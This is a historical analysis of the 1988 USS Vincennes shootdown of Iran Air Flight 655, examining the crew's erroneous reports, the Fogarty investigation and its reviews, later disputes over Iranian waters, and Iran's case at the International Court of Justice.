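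The warnings about F-14s and the holiday weekend gave Rogers a fair reason to consider an attack more likely before the aircraft took off. Once it was in the air, he had to be careful not to count those warnings again as new evidence. That mistake is easy to make when a list puts "F-14s have moved to Bandar Abbas" next to "the aircraft is descending", and a long list can also make the case seem stronger than it is.

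The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought neither was critical. He argued that without the report of a military code, the crew would still have had to assume the unidentified aircraft was hostile, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

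A descent towards the ship is much more likely from an attacker than from an airliner that has just taken off, although Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft can still attack. The true observations fitted an Airbus about as well as an F-14. Without the two false reports, Rogers's case would have depended heavily on what he had expected before the aircraft took off.

### Scenario fulfilment

Because the tapes and the testimony differed so much, Fogarty asked the navy to send a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain. He wanted to know whether the situation had impaired the crew's ability to perceive and pass on data. The two specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", which means unconsciously distorting incoming information to fit an expected event.

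They applied the idea mainly to the tactical information coordinator, who had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. In that state, they wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data" and misperceive things to keep the story consistent. He could have looked at a rising altitude and reported a falling one without lying. Fogarty added that the coordinator saw the officer above him as a weak leader and began to take the lead. The coordinator said that he had used every gap on the circuit to keep the senior officers informed, in case the boats distracted them.

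Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The coordinator's own check had produced only a Mode III reply, but he did not change his mind. Others in the room took the absence of radar signals to mean that a fighter was flying with its radar off. The errors about height and speed also mostly made the aircraft seem to be attacking, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions.

But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, when every witness knew that the ship had destroyed an airliner. Nobody had measured the crew's stress or recorded where the coordinator was looking. The diagnosis came after the technical analysis had failed to explain his reports, and it is hard to test because it could explain almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more dangerous. The specialists wrote only that the concept "could" seem to apply.

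This explanation is most convincing about why the crew did not question a dive once someone had reported one. It is less convincing about where the report came from, since the coordinator may simply have confused two columns of figures, and it does not explain the remembered speed of 445 knots. Both explanations may also apply, because a man who expects an attack is less likely to notice that he has read the wrong number.

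### Why nobody corrected the reports

The adviser was in the best position to stop the false report of a descent from reaching Rogers. The console directly in front of him could display the aircraft's altitude, and Crist concluded that a quick look would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. He did not look, and during the last minute and 40 seconds he told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had veered out of its flight path and was diving at the ship. He explained to the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

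One level below him, the inexperienced air-warfare coordinator should have questioned what the operators were saying. But he was struggling with his console, pressing the wrong buttons, and he too believed he had seen the military code. He later remembered the aircraft as being at 6,000 to 7,000 feet when the ship engaged it. Even if he had been free to supervise, he might have confirmed the mistake.

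Each officer relied on the one below to have checked the facts. Rogers trusted the adviser, who trusted the petty officers.

The large displays could not make up for this, because they showed the label "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol but not its altitude, the clearest evidence against an attack. The navy's remedies later included redesigned displays.

The voice circuits made errors harder to trace. The main circuit was crowded, and its quality became so poor that the crew had to switch between two channels. Operators did not always follow the standard procedure for saying who was calling whom. The operator on the military frequency said he had reported a decreasing altitude on another circuit without giving a track number, so a listener could not have checked which aircraft he meant. Another operator recalled hearing that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet, but his console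 had no altitude display. Several people repeating the descent could seem to confirm it independently even if they had all heard it from one man.

Few reports are more worth checking on the console than one that an aircraft has stopped climbing and begun to dive, made seconds before the captain must decide whether to fire. Crowe defended the officers by pointing out, correctly, that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the middle of a fight. But in the same endorsement he wrote that the adviser or the coordinator should confirm reports of exactly this kind.

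## The Fogarty investigation and its verdict, July to August 1988

The crew's mistaken account of a diving F-14 reached Washington within hours, and the American government presented it to the public before anyone had analysed the ship's tapes. President Reagan's national security adviser telephoned him at 4:52 a.m. to say that the navy had apparently destroyed an Iranian fighter. He did not hear until 9:50 that the Defense Department now thought it was an airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988). His statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988) called the shooting "a proper defensive action" and, in the same paragraph, promised a full investigation.

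### The first public account

Admiral Crowe briefed reporters at the Pentagon that afternoon. The table sets what he told them beside what Fogarty's team later established.

| | Crowe on 3 July | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots at the end |
| Altitude at impact | 7,000 to 9,000 ft | 13,500 ft |
| Flight path | Descending | Climbing throughout |
| Position | Outside the airway | Inside it, 3.4 miles from the centreline |
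| Transponder | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | A civil code only |
| Visibility | Two to five miles | Eight to ten miles |
| Fighting before take-off | 40 minutes | 32 minutes after the reported shots at the helicopter, four minutes after the American ships opened fire |

Crowe was probably repeating what the Vincennes had reported, since the ship's message that day contained similar mistakes about speed, altitude, descent and transponder code. The Los Angeles Times, in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, later compared his account with Fogarty's and found Crowe wrong about speed, altitude, airway and transponder.

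A Pentagon spokesman then told reporters that the airliner had sent a military signal as well as a civil one. ABC News contradicted him in August, citing officials who knew the inquiry's findings, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *The World* (1988).

Early reports from a battle are often wrong, and Crowe said he was speaking from the information then available, but he still passed judgment on the captain. When a reporter asked whether the captain had been impetuous, Crowe answered that the captain had "conducted himself with circumspection", according to the Los Angeles Times transcript, *Crowe*. Six weeks later, when Crowe had to review the investigation, he accepted that the reports of a descent, a military signal and a position outside the airway had been mistakes, but his opinion of the captain had not changed.

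### How Fogarty worked

General Crist appointed Fogarty on the day of the shootdown. Fogarty was the director of policy and plans on Crist's staff, and Crist was the first officer to review his report. Crist's headquarters had sent out the rules of engagement that Fogarty would have to assess, so every judgement on the rules came from inside the command that had issued them. Rear Admiral Less, whose agreement to the shot was also under investigation, served under Crist. None of this shows that Fogarty was biased, and he published findings that embarrassed the navy.

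Fogarty reached Bahrain on the evening of 5 July with a team of five officers, and two more joined a few days later. They interviewed people aboard the Vincennes, the Elmer Montgomery, the Sides and Less's flagship, then held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July. Less, Rogers, the air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer were parties to the investigation, a status for people whose conduct is in question. The two petty officers whose reports had misled others gave evidence only as witnesses.

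Couriers had meanwhile carried the ship's tapes to a naval laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, keeping a record of who held them. Analysts extracted the data and came to Bahrain to explain it. Fogarty's staff combined the testimony and the recordings into a single timeline. This was their most valuable work, because it showed how much the witnesses' memories differed from what their consoles had displayed.

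Fogarty asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, but had received none of them when he signed his report on 28 July. The recorder might have shown whether the pilots heard the warnings.

### What he concluded

Fogarty found that Rogers had not knowingly shot down an airliner, and that he reasonably believed the aircraft threatened his own ship and the Elmer Montgomery. Given the information he had and the few minutes available, Rogers "acted in a prudent manner". Fogarty also found that Rogers and Less had chosen and applied the right rules of engagement against both the boats and the aircraft. He judged Less's agreement "correct" and credited him with good judgement for ordering a warning first. He found no one in the navy negligent or culpable, and concluded that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly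 low over a gunfight.

But Fogarty also wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers for his picture of events, he "might not have engaged". The wording is cautious, but it implies that the correct information was on board and could have saved the airliner.

Fogarty reconciled the two by judging Rogers on the information "available to and used by" him. But information can be available without being used. The aircraft's true altitude was available on a console within the adviser's reach, and nobody used it. Someone therefore failed to look if the test is what was available to the ship, but if the test is what Rogers was told, he acted on the reports he had.

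Fogarty called the ship's battle doctrine sound. But he also found that Rogers's changes to the watch for the Gulf had left the air-warfare coordinator with little to do beyond operating his console, and had made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently.

Fogarty acknowledged reasons why a captain might fire too soon. He named "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors at work, and listed the Stark again among the grounds for the decision to fire. The incident gave Rogers a reason to fear waiting, but no information about the aircraft in front of him. Fogarty also observed that the navy's identification equipment was designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could engage a target at longer range, and often more quickly, than its sensors could evaluate one. In the Gulf, a ship could therefore destroy an aircraft before the ship's crew could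 reliably identify it.

### What he recommended

Fogarty advised against disciplinary or administrative action, and against any change to the rules of engagement. Most of his other proposals were meant to get correct facts to the captain:

- The navy should consider showing altitude on the large displays, and should find a way to make the transponder readout follow a selected aircraft automatically.
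- The Vincennes should strengthen the coordinator's position and relieve the adviser of his radio duties.
- Crews should train among airliners, real or simulated. In live missile exercises, for instance, some target drones could fly like airliners, with civil codes, close to simulated attackers.
- The navy should study how stress affects people aboard ships as complex as this one, and consider a psychological profile for those who serve in them.

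He also wanted radio warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a known place, so that a pilot could tell the call was for him. Crist rejected this on the grounds that the task force had already issued an adequate new wording.

Another proposal shows how little an ordinary airliner's crew could do to show that their aircraft was harmless. Fogarty considered visual identification the only positive way to tell an airliner from a potential attacker, but the United States did not have enough aircraft nearby to provide it around the clock. He therefore suggested telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft flying to or from Iran harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was assigned 14,000 feet, so under this rule it would have been suspect all the way to Dubai, even if its crew had followed their flight plan perfectly.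 Fogarty saw this difficulty and proposed that flights climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing. Crist rejected the message to Iran too, because the International Civil Aviation Organization was already dealing with the relevant parts of it.

### Crist and Crowe on what mattered

Crist signed his endorsement on 5 August and Crowe followed on 18 August. Both supported Rogers, but for different reasons.

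Crist thought Rogers had made the correct decision on the information he had, but that his subordinates had misinformed him. He put most weight on the adviser's unchecked report that the aircraft was descending, which he thought may have been pivotal. He declined to criticise Rogers for concentrating on the boats, since the captain could rely on his adviser to monitor the air.

Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. Without them, he argued, Rogers would still have faced six problems that "he could not control or discount":

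- The ship was already fighting.
- The aircraft had come from a military airfield.
- It was heading for the ship.
- It was sending out no radar signals that would identify it.
- It did not answer warnings.
- There was very little time.

Two of these describe the ship's predicament, and the other four also fit an Airbus flying to Dubai. Crowe still wrote that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was no other "prudent or responsible course".

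At a news conference on 19 August, Crowe and Defense Secretary Carlucci went further and claimed that even together the mistakes were not decisive. The Los Angeles Times attributed the remark to Crowe in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, and to Carlucci in another report.

Crowe argued that the F-14 report made no difference because the aircraft would have kept the label "unknown assumed enemy" without it. Crist had ordered that labelling rule corrected two weeks earlier. In the fuller copy of the report released by the U.S. Department of Defense, he put "all" in quotation marks when he referred to the instruction to label all contacts from Iran this way. Crowe was therefore defending the decision with a rule that Crist already thought needed fixing, which weakens the claim that nothing the Americans controlled would have made a difference. This does not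 count against Rogers, who had to work with the guidance as it stood.

Fogarty had written that Iran must share the responsibility, and Crist left that opinion unchanged. Crowe went further, holding that Iran's actions were the "proximate cause" and that Iran bore the principal responsibility. He wrote that it was "unconscionable" to ignore American warnings about the dangers of flying in the Gulf, and that the aircraft's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer was "significantly negligent".

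Part of this is fair, since Revolutionary Guard boats had been threatening merchant ships since early that morning, Iran mixed airliners and fighters at one airfield, and the notice to airmen had told pilots to listen for these calls. But the American ships had been firing for only four minutes when Flight 655 took off. The airport's controllers could have held the flight only if the Revolutionary Guard, a force separate from the regular military, had told them about the battle almost at once. Crowe himself thought the airliner had probably not been told. The Los Angeles Times reported that when reporters asked whether the controllers would have known, Carlucci replied that it was not America's job to make the Iranian military talk to the airport. The warnings were also ambiguous, which weakens the charge that the pilot was negligent.

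### The withdrawn censure

Crist was the only reviewer who tried to hold anyone to account. He rejected Fogarty's advice to take no action and issued a letter of censure to the adviser for failing to make sure the information he gave the captain was accurate. The letter was "non-punitive", so it would stay private and out of his service record.

Crowe recommended against the censure. He did not think the adviser's performance was culpable, and he argued that such a letter is meant to help an officer improve without harming his career, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. Carlucci agreed and on 19 August ordered the censure withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told reporters that in these circumstances there was "no such thing as a non-punitive letter". The newspaper wrongly credited the proposal to Fogarty's panel.

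A reader with only one released copy of the report could easily miss this disagreement. Censors removed the paragraphs on the censure from the fuller copy. A second copy, from the U.S. Department of Defense, includes them but omits Crist's rejection of Fogarty's advice and his order on the labelling rule.

The argument about publicity is reasonable up to a point, but the only formal criticism of anyone's conduct was dropped for a reason that had little to do with that conduct. Crist's position was not entirely consistent either, because he had approved Fogarty's opinion that nobody was negligent while censuring a man for not checking a vital fact.

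### Judging a decision by what the captain believed

All the reviewers judged Rogers by roughly the same standard. They asked whether he honestly believed an attack was coming and whether that belief was reasonable in his position. The aircraft's true identity was not part of the test, so the judgement that he had acted properly could stand even though nearly every factual claim first offered to support it turned out to be false.

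There is good reason to judge captains by what they knew at the time, because a captain cannot act on what he does not know. Punishing him for a bad outcome would punish him for bad luck as well as bad judgement. It would also teach other captains to wait for certainty, and the Stark's crew never had that certainty.

The standard works less well for a crew of several hundred who share the work of establishing the facts. Rogers's belief was reasonable because his adviser had told him that a fighter was diving at the ship. The adviser and Less had also trusted other people's reports. Most of these excuses are plausible individually. But the crew had the aircraft's correct altitude on its screens for the entire flight, and a test that examines one person's belief at a time cannot count the crew's mistake as a failure.

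It can count as one only if the reviewers also ask whether each person made a reasonable effort to check. Crist asked this about the adviser and concluded that he had not. Crowe gave more weight to how hard it is to check anything during a fight.

### What could have stopped the shot

Crowe held that the civil code, the airway and the altitude would not have settled whether the aircraft was hostile, because each was compatible with an attack. At the news conference he explained that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he needed to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Crowe was therefore asking for proof that the aircraft was not hostile, rather than proof that it was, and he wrote that "The proof never came."

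Very little could have supplied that proof. Nobody could see the aircraft, because there was haze and the Americans had no fighters overhead. The aircraft was never going to climb above 25,000 feet. The pilot could have answered the radio or turned away if he had known that the calls were meant for him. Even a friendly answer might not have been enough, given the guidance on suicide attacks.

If Crowe was right, a perfectly informed crew would probably have shot down the airliner too. The fault would then lie mainly in the rules and the policy of fighting beneath an airway, and better displays would not have helped much. But Fogarty left the rules unchanged and recommended better displays, and Crowe supported him. Crowe also suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes sense only if a captain might hold fire on learning that it was climbing.

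He also considers each piece of evidence separately, but several weak clues can be persuasive together. An attacker may well send a civil code, follow an airway or climb, but one that does all three on a morning when an airliner is overdue on that route is much less likely. Fogarty's "might not have engaged" is the more convincing judgement, though nobody could prove what Rogers would have done.

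### How sure a captain should be

The rules required Rogers to fire if he judged an attack imminent, but did not specify how confident he had to be. None of the reviewers suggested a figure. A simple calculation of expected deaths gives a benchmark for this.

Let p be the chance that the aircraft will carry out a successful attack if the ship holds fire. Let A be the number of people a wrong shot would kill, and D the number a successful attack would kill. On average, holding fire costs p × D lives and firing costs (1 − p) × A. The two are equal when:

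p* = A ÷ (A + D)

If the chance of a successful attack is higher than p*, firing is expected to save lives. The table uses the 290 people on Flight 655, the 37 who died on the Stark, and an assumed crew of 330 on the cruiser.

| What the captain has in mind | A | D | Break-even p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner, or an attack as deadly as the one on the Stark | 290 | 37 | 89% |
| An airliner, or an attack that kills the whole crew | 290 | 330 | 47% |
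| An F-14 with two men aboard that may not attack, or an attack as deadly as the one on the Stark | 2 | 37 | 5% |

The label "F-14" therefore made an attack seem more likely, and it also meant that the lives of the 290 people on board were not weighed against that risk. A captain who is sure an aircraft is a fighter needs only a small chance of attack to justify firing. If he thinks it could be an airliner, he needs to be fairly confident that it will attack, or very confident if the likely damage to his ship resembles the Stark's. This is the main problem with Crowe's view that Rogers had to treat an unidentified aircraft just as he would an F-14.

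The calculation gives every life the same weight, although a captain has a special duty to his crew. If each sailor counts twice, or if the airliner is half empty, the first two figures fall to 80 and 31 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the missiles always hit, and that hitting the aircraft always prevents the attack. It leaves out deterrence and the risk of a wider war. It treats the decision as a single moment, so it omits the value of what the captain might learn by waiting. The probability p is the chance of a successful attack, which is lower than the chance of an attempted one.

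How strong the evidence from the flight had to be to justify firing depends on the odds at take-off. On the earlier estimate of eight to three for an airliner, with one F-14 in five attacking, 55 aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas at that hour would include 40 airliners, 12 harmless F-14s and three attackers. Shooting down all 55 would kill 11,624 people aboard the harmless aircraft. Letting them all through would kill 111 people if each attack were as deadly as the one on the Stark, or 990 if each killed the cruiser's whole crew. To justify firing, the evidence therefore had to be at least 105 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft on the first assumption, or 12 times on the second. If every F-14 had been an attacker, these thresholds would fall to about 21 and two.

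If the aircraft had really been transmitting a military code and diving, that evidence might have met that requirement. The correct observations, such as the silence, the course and the gradual gain in speed, fall well short of most of the range, because an airliner would have produced nearly all of them. On these numbers, the two errors together were decisive, contrary to Crowe and Carlucci's view.

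Rogers did not have these figures, and he had been told of both the code and the dive. If he believed the reports completely, he was well above the 5 per cent line, and the finding that he acted reasonably is easy to accept. The finding is harder to accept if he had any real doubt about what the aircraft was, and about two minutes before he decided, one of his officers had stood up and called "possible COMAIR". If Rogers thought an F-14 was as likely to attack as not, and expected a loss like the Stark's, a 6 per cent chance that the aircraft was an airliner would have been enough to make holding fire the better choice. If he expected to lose everyone aboard the Vincennes, the figure would have been 36 per cent.

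## Disputes over the verdict, 1988 to 1996

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe disagreed about which errors mattered, but all three judged Rogers as a captain who was already in a gunfight when an unknown aircraft came towards him. Most later challenges to their verdict concerned the preceding hour. Another American captain, a group of journalists and the Iranian government argued that Rogers had followed the boats into Iranian waters because he wanted a gunfight. If they were right, he was partly responsible for the lack of time that excused his mistake.

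### The international aviation inquiry

On 20 July 1988, eight days before Fogarty signed his report, all 15 members of the United Nations Security Council, including the United States, adopted Resolution 616. They expressed distress at the loss of the airliner, offered condolences and welcomed an inquiry by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but did not assign blame.

ICAO's investigators concluded in their November report that the cruiser's crew had taken the airliner for a military aircraft with hostile intentions. The United States later quoted the report's findings in its pleadings, which appear in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000).

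The investigators' findings on the pilots' silence helped both sides. Iran Air had told its crews in September 1986 to monitor the civil emergency frequency at all times in the Gulf, and Flight 655's briefing material included the notice. The investigators found no sign of a radio fault, and the United States argued that the pilots had no practical reason for not listening. But only one of the four calls on the civil frequency, sent by the USS Sides 57 seconds before the missile launch, was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. The warnings also gave the aircraft's ground speed, which was about 50 knots higher than the speed the pilots would have read on their instruments.

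The inquiry also showed that Iran had missed a chance to prevent the disaster. Its armed forces had a "red alert" procedure for warning air traffic controllers of danger, and controllers had sometimes used it to recall aircraft in flight. The military did not activate it on 3 July. The American ships opened fire more than 11 minutes before the missiles hit the airliner, so a prompt alert might have brought it back.

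In its *Memorial* (1990), Iran objected that ICAO had taken much of its account from Fogarty's censored report and could not confirm it. The objection is fair for events inside the ship but weaker for the radio warnings, which records from a British warship, HMS Beaver, also confirmed.

On 17 March 1989 ICAO's governing council adopted a resolution that Iran understood as finding that the shootdown was an accident. Iran complained that the council had condemned other states for shooting down airliners but did not condemn the United States.

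### Carlson and the "Robo Cruiser"

The most damaging American critic was David Carlson, captain of the Sides, who had judged on the day that the aircraft was no threat. He had watched the Vincennes for a month, and in September 1989 he wrote about her in Proceedings, the Naval Institute's magazine. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit" and that people had nicknamed her "Robo Cruiser".

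His main example was an encounter on 2 June, which the U.S. Naval Institute article describes from interviews. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it for war supplies bound for Iraq, as international law allowed. The Vincennes took control of the Sides and ordered it to fall in about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Robert Hattan, who was about to hand over command of the Sides to Carlson, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed with him, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off and watch.

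Rogers described the same encounter in his book, *Storm Center* (1992), as one in which nobody wanted to escalate. He dated it to 14 June, during his second patrol, but accepted that the date was wrong when the Naval Institute's writer asked him about it.

Hattan's account makes it hard to dismiss the story as Carlson's grudge, but it concerns one encounter, in which the Vincennes fired no shots. Carlson was also not a neutral witness. His crew had recognised a civil transponder code, but the information did not reach him, and he admitted that he should have pressed Rogers to reconsider. The encounter is better evidence that Rogers liked to get close to Iranian ships than that he was quick to fire. It also shows that a superior restrained him when a junior captain had time to object.

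### The order of events before the first shot

The dispute over 3 July was largely about a few minutes before the American ships opened fire. The United States told the court that the boats had turned towards the ships and begun high-speed attack runs, and that Rogers had then asked permission to fire. It also said that both sides were still in international waters when the shooting began.

Admiral Crowe undermined this version in July 1992, when he told the House Armed Services Committee that the boats had turned at "time 42", meaning 0642Z. By then Rogers had asked for and received permission to fire. The Naval Institute article also puts the crossing into Iranian waters at about 0640Z.

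| Order | Times given by Crowe and the Naval Institute | American pleading of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0639Z: Rogers asks permission to fire | Boats turn and begin attack runs |
| 2 | 0640Z: the ships enter Iranian waters | Rogers asks permission and receives it |
| 3 | 0641Z: Rogers receives permission | The ships open fire in international waters |
| 4 | 0642Z: boats turn towards the ships | The Vincennes moves into Iranian waters while defending itself |
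| 5 | 0643Z: the ships open fire | |

If the times in the middle column are right, that turn cannot have been Rogers's reason for asking permission to fire, because Less had agreed before the turn happened. But the gaps are only a minute or two, and other times in the official record of that morning disagree by as much. Crowe was also speaking from memory four years later.

A navy camera crew filmed from the cruiser's bridge, and their video gives the critics some support. It shows the two American ships passing one boat that had stopped and another whose crew were relaxing on deck. Later the boats return fire, and their rounds fall hundreds of yards short. According to the Naval Institute article, the splashes appeared 45 seconds after the first American shots. The article also questions whether bullets made the dents in the cruiser's bow, because the paint in them was intact.

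The video shows two calm boats nearby, but not what the crews of the others, several miles ahead, were about to do. The rules allowed a captain to fire in response to hostile intent, so Rogers could act lawfully even if the Iranians had not shot first. The video is better evidence against the claim that a swarm of boats had attacked the ships without provocation.

The helicopter's part is also disputed. Its pilot testified in 1988 that he had flown within two to three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away. In 1992 he denied flying closer than four miles. If his sworn testimony was right, the hostile act that began the pursuit happened because the American crew had flown closer than ordered. That would weaken the American description of an unprovoked attack, though it would not have entitled the Iranians to shoot at the helicopter.

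Rogers gave different reasons for heading north. He told the Naval Institute's writer that he wanted the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles, but the article points out that the helicopter was already within missile range and could fly away three times as fast as the ship could approach. He told another publication that he had been losing radio contact beyond 15 miles. That is a better reason for moving closer to the helicopter, though not for chasing the boats.

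Carlson asked why Rogers had requested permission at all, since no captain needed it against an imminent threat. Rogers replied that his training had taught him "to ask the boss", and on another occasion said that asking was a good idea if there was time. The request was cautious, and critics should not hold it against him, but it suggests he did not think he had to fire at once.

### "Sea of Lies" and Crowe's answer

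These questions reached a wide audience in July 1992, when Newsweek published "Sea of Lies", a joint investigation with the ABC programme Nightline. Its main charge, as summarised by IRE, an American association of investigative journalists, was that the Reagan and Bush administrations had covered up a secret naval war against Iran. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Senator Sam Nunn called for an inquiry.

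Crowe denied before Congress that the navy had been trying to provoke the gunboats. He admitted that it had carried out secret operations, but said that publicity would have endangered American lives and that the military had reported them to Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adm. Crowe Denies Vincennes Sought to Provoke Attacks* (1992). Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he had already rebutted a claim that the Americans had seized several Iranian vessels besides the minelayer Iran Ajr.

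Some of Newsweek's claims could be true without the others. The Vincennes could have chased the boats into Iranian waters even if there was no secret war and no plan in Washington to provoke a fight. The first public accounts were certainly wrong in ways that favoured the United States. On 14 July 1988 Vice-President George Bush told the United Nations that the Vincennes had gone to help a neutral ship under attack, and that Iranian boats had then attacked the cruiser too, but no merchant ship had asked for help that morning.

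In its next court filing, the Islamic Republic of Iran (1992) used the Newsweek article and the Nightline transcript, and said that Iranian boats had not threatened any neutral ship. This goes too far in the other direction, because the Montgomery's crew had watched armed boats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, though about three hours before the gunfight.

When a congressman asked whether he found any fault with Rogers, Crowe answered that he found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". Military law allows superiors to hold a commander accountable for performing badly even if he has committed no crime. The navy left Rogers in command after the shootdown and in 1990 gave him the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain.

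### Iranian waters

By 1992 there was little doubt that the Vincennes had been inside Iran's 12-mile limit when it fired at the airliner. ICAO's report gives the ship's position at launch, based on navigation data supplied by American officers. Fogarty's investigation had also recorded the position, although the Naval Institute article says that the public version of his report does not mention the crossing. The United States conceded the point in court in March 1991, describing the area as "waters claimed by Iran as territorial waters". The Pentagon acknowledged it publicly in 1992, and Crowe told Congress that the ship's tapes gave the time of the crossing to the second.

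In June 1992, Rogers still maintained to the Naval Institute's writer that "at no time were we in Iranian territorial waters." A few days later, on television, he called the matter "a problem of semantics."

The rules of engagement barred American ships from Iranian waters unless they were pursuing an attacker who still posed an imminent threat. The ships arguably met this condition if the boats turned to attack before the ships entered Iranian waters. If the boats turned only afterwards, the ships probably did not meet it, because by then about 25 minutes had passed since the shots at the helicopter, and the helicopter was safe.

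American officials offered several legal grounds for the ship's entry into Iranian waters. In court they relied mainly on self-defence, arguing that a ship under attack may manoeuvre wherever it needs to. This argument is persuasive if the attack began outside Iranian waters. They also cited a clause in a 1955 treaty with Iran that lets warships in distress enter each other's waters, but that clause applies more naturally to a ship in a storm or with engine failure than to one chasing another vessel.

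Crowe told Congress that the ship had a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. But a ship that enters those waters to fight the coastal state's boats is not in innocent passage. The Naval Institute article also considered the right of hot pursuit, which under the law of the sea lets a country chase a foreign ship beyond that country's waters after an offence there. The right ends when the fleeing ship reaches its home waters, so it could not justify chasing Iranian boats into Iran's waters.

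### A self-created emergency

The critics' best argument is that Rogers had time to make other choices before the gunfight began. He had less than four minutes to judge the aircraft, but 24 minutes passed between the report of shots at the helicopter and his request to fire on the boats. During that period he could have recalled the helicopter, slowed down or waited to see where the boats went. The Naval Institute article says that he steamed at top speed for 30 minutes instead. When the airliner took off, he and his tactical action officer were occupied with the gunfight.

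Crowe had listed the fight among the problems Rogers "could not control or discount". Rogers could not control it at 0654Z, but he had much more control over it at 0620Z. Whether he was at fault therefore depends on his earlier decisions as well as on how he acted at 0654Z.

But Rogers did not create the situation alone. The surface commander had sent him north to investigate, and later gave permission to fire after Less agreed. Carlson thought the investigators had not pursued whether Rogers sought the fight because blaming him for it would have meant blaming Less for approving it, though Carlson had no direct evidence of their motives. The Iranian crews also contributed by threatening merchant ships and, if the helicopter crew were right, by firing on an American aircraft. Warships could not protect shipping if they withdrew whenever armed boats appeared.

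Whether Rogers's belief about the aircraft was reasonable is a separate question from who was responsible for the fight. Iran might send a fighter to help its boats whether or not the Americans had started the battle, and might even be more likely to do so if foreign warships had chased the boats into its waters. A captain who picks an unnecessary fight can therefore have good reason to expect an air attack and still be to blame for being in that position.

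The crossing probably mattered less than the fight. ICAO's published positions put the Vincennes only about five nautical miles further north when it launched its missiles than at 0610Z. If the ship had stayed at its 0610Z position, an airliner on the same course would still have passed about seven miles away instead of four, and Rogers would have had roughly 50 seconds more before the airliner came within ten miles. Avoiding the gunfight would have given his crew far more time to check the aircraft's altitude and one less reason to expect an attack.

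On this view, Rogers should have faced a stricter test for pursuing the boats than for firing at the aircraft, because he had more time to decide on the pursuit and had his superiors on the radio. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly against the boats, but he did not examine whether the pursuit justified fighting beneath an airway and endangering people, like those on Flight 655, who had no part in either side's choices.

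### The legal argument about self-defence

Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another but preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, so Iran also had to show that a treaty gave the court authority over this one. Iran cited three treaties, and the United States objected to each.

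| Treaty | Iran's argument | American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | Iran could appeal against the ICAO Council's resolution | The resolution was not the kind of decision a state can appeal |
| Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft (1971) | It applies to "any person", including a navy's crew | It covers crimes by individuals, not acts of armed forces, and Iran had not tried negotiation or arbitration |
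| Treaty of Amity (1955) | The shootdown violated promises of peace, fair treatment and free commerce | The treaty had nothing to do with the incident, and Iran had invoked it late and without trying diplomacy |

In its account of the facts, the United States linked the aircraft to the gunfight. It said that Iranian boats had attacked American ships, that an unidentified aircraft had approached during the battle, and that Rogers had fired "as a matter of necessity". This link was important because the airliner had attacked nobody, so any armed attack the court found would have to be the one by the boats.

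The International Court of Justice would then have had to decide whether a few speedboats firing on a helicopter and a warship amounted to an armed attack. The Revolutionary Guard was part of the Iranian state, so the difficulty was whether the force used was serious enough. In 1986 the court had distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones. Iran set out a strict test in its other case against the United States, over the oil platforms. According to the contents list of a pleading published by the court, self-defence required an earlier armed attack by the other state and an immediate necessity that left no alternative.

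Some lawyers treat a ship's right to protect itself as separate from a state's right to go to war in its own defence, so that a captain may respond even to a small attack. Others think both rights come from the same rule, and that a small attack permits only a small response. The difference matters little in practice when boats are shooting at a ship, but it matters more when the ship destroys something that has not attacked. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. That suggests an attack on one ship can be enough, but it does not settle how the law treats a captain who mistakes his target.

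In its 1990 memorial, Iran denied that the American ships had misidentified the flight. It argued that the Vincennes's crew had the airline timetable aboard and knew that Flight 655 was due and had not yet passed. But the crew still had to match the timetable to a radar contact, and ICAO's investigators concluded that the crew could not positively identify an aircraft without its flight plan and progress reports. The evidence of honest confusion aboard the ship is much stronger than Iran's case for a knowing attack.

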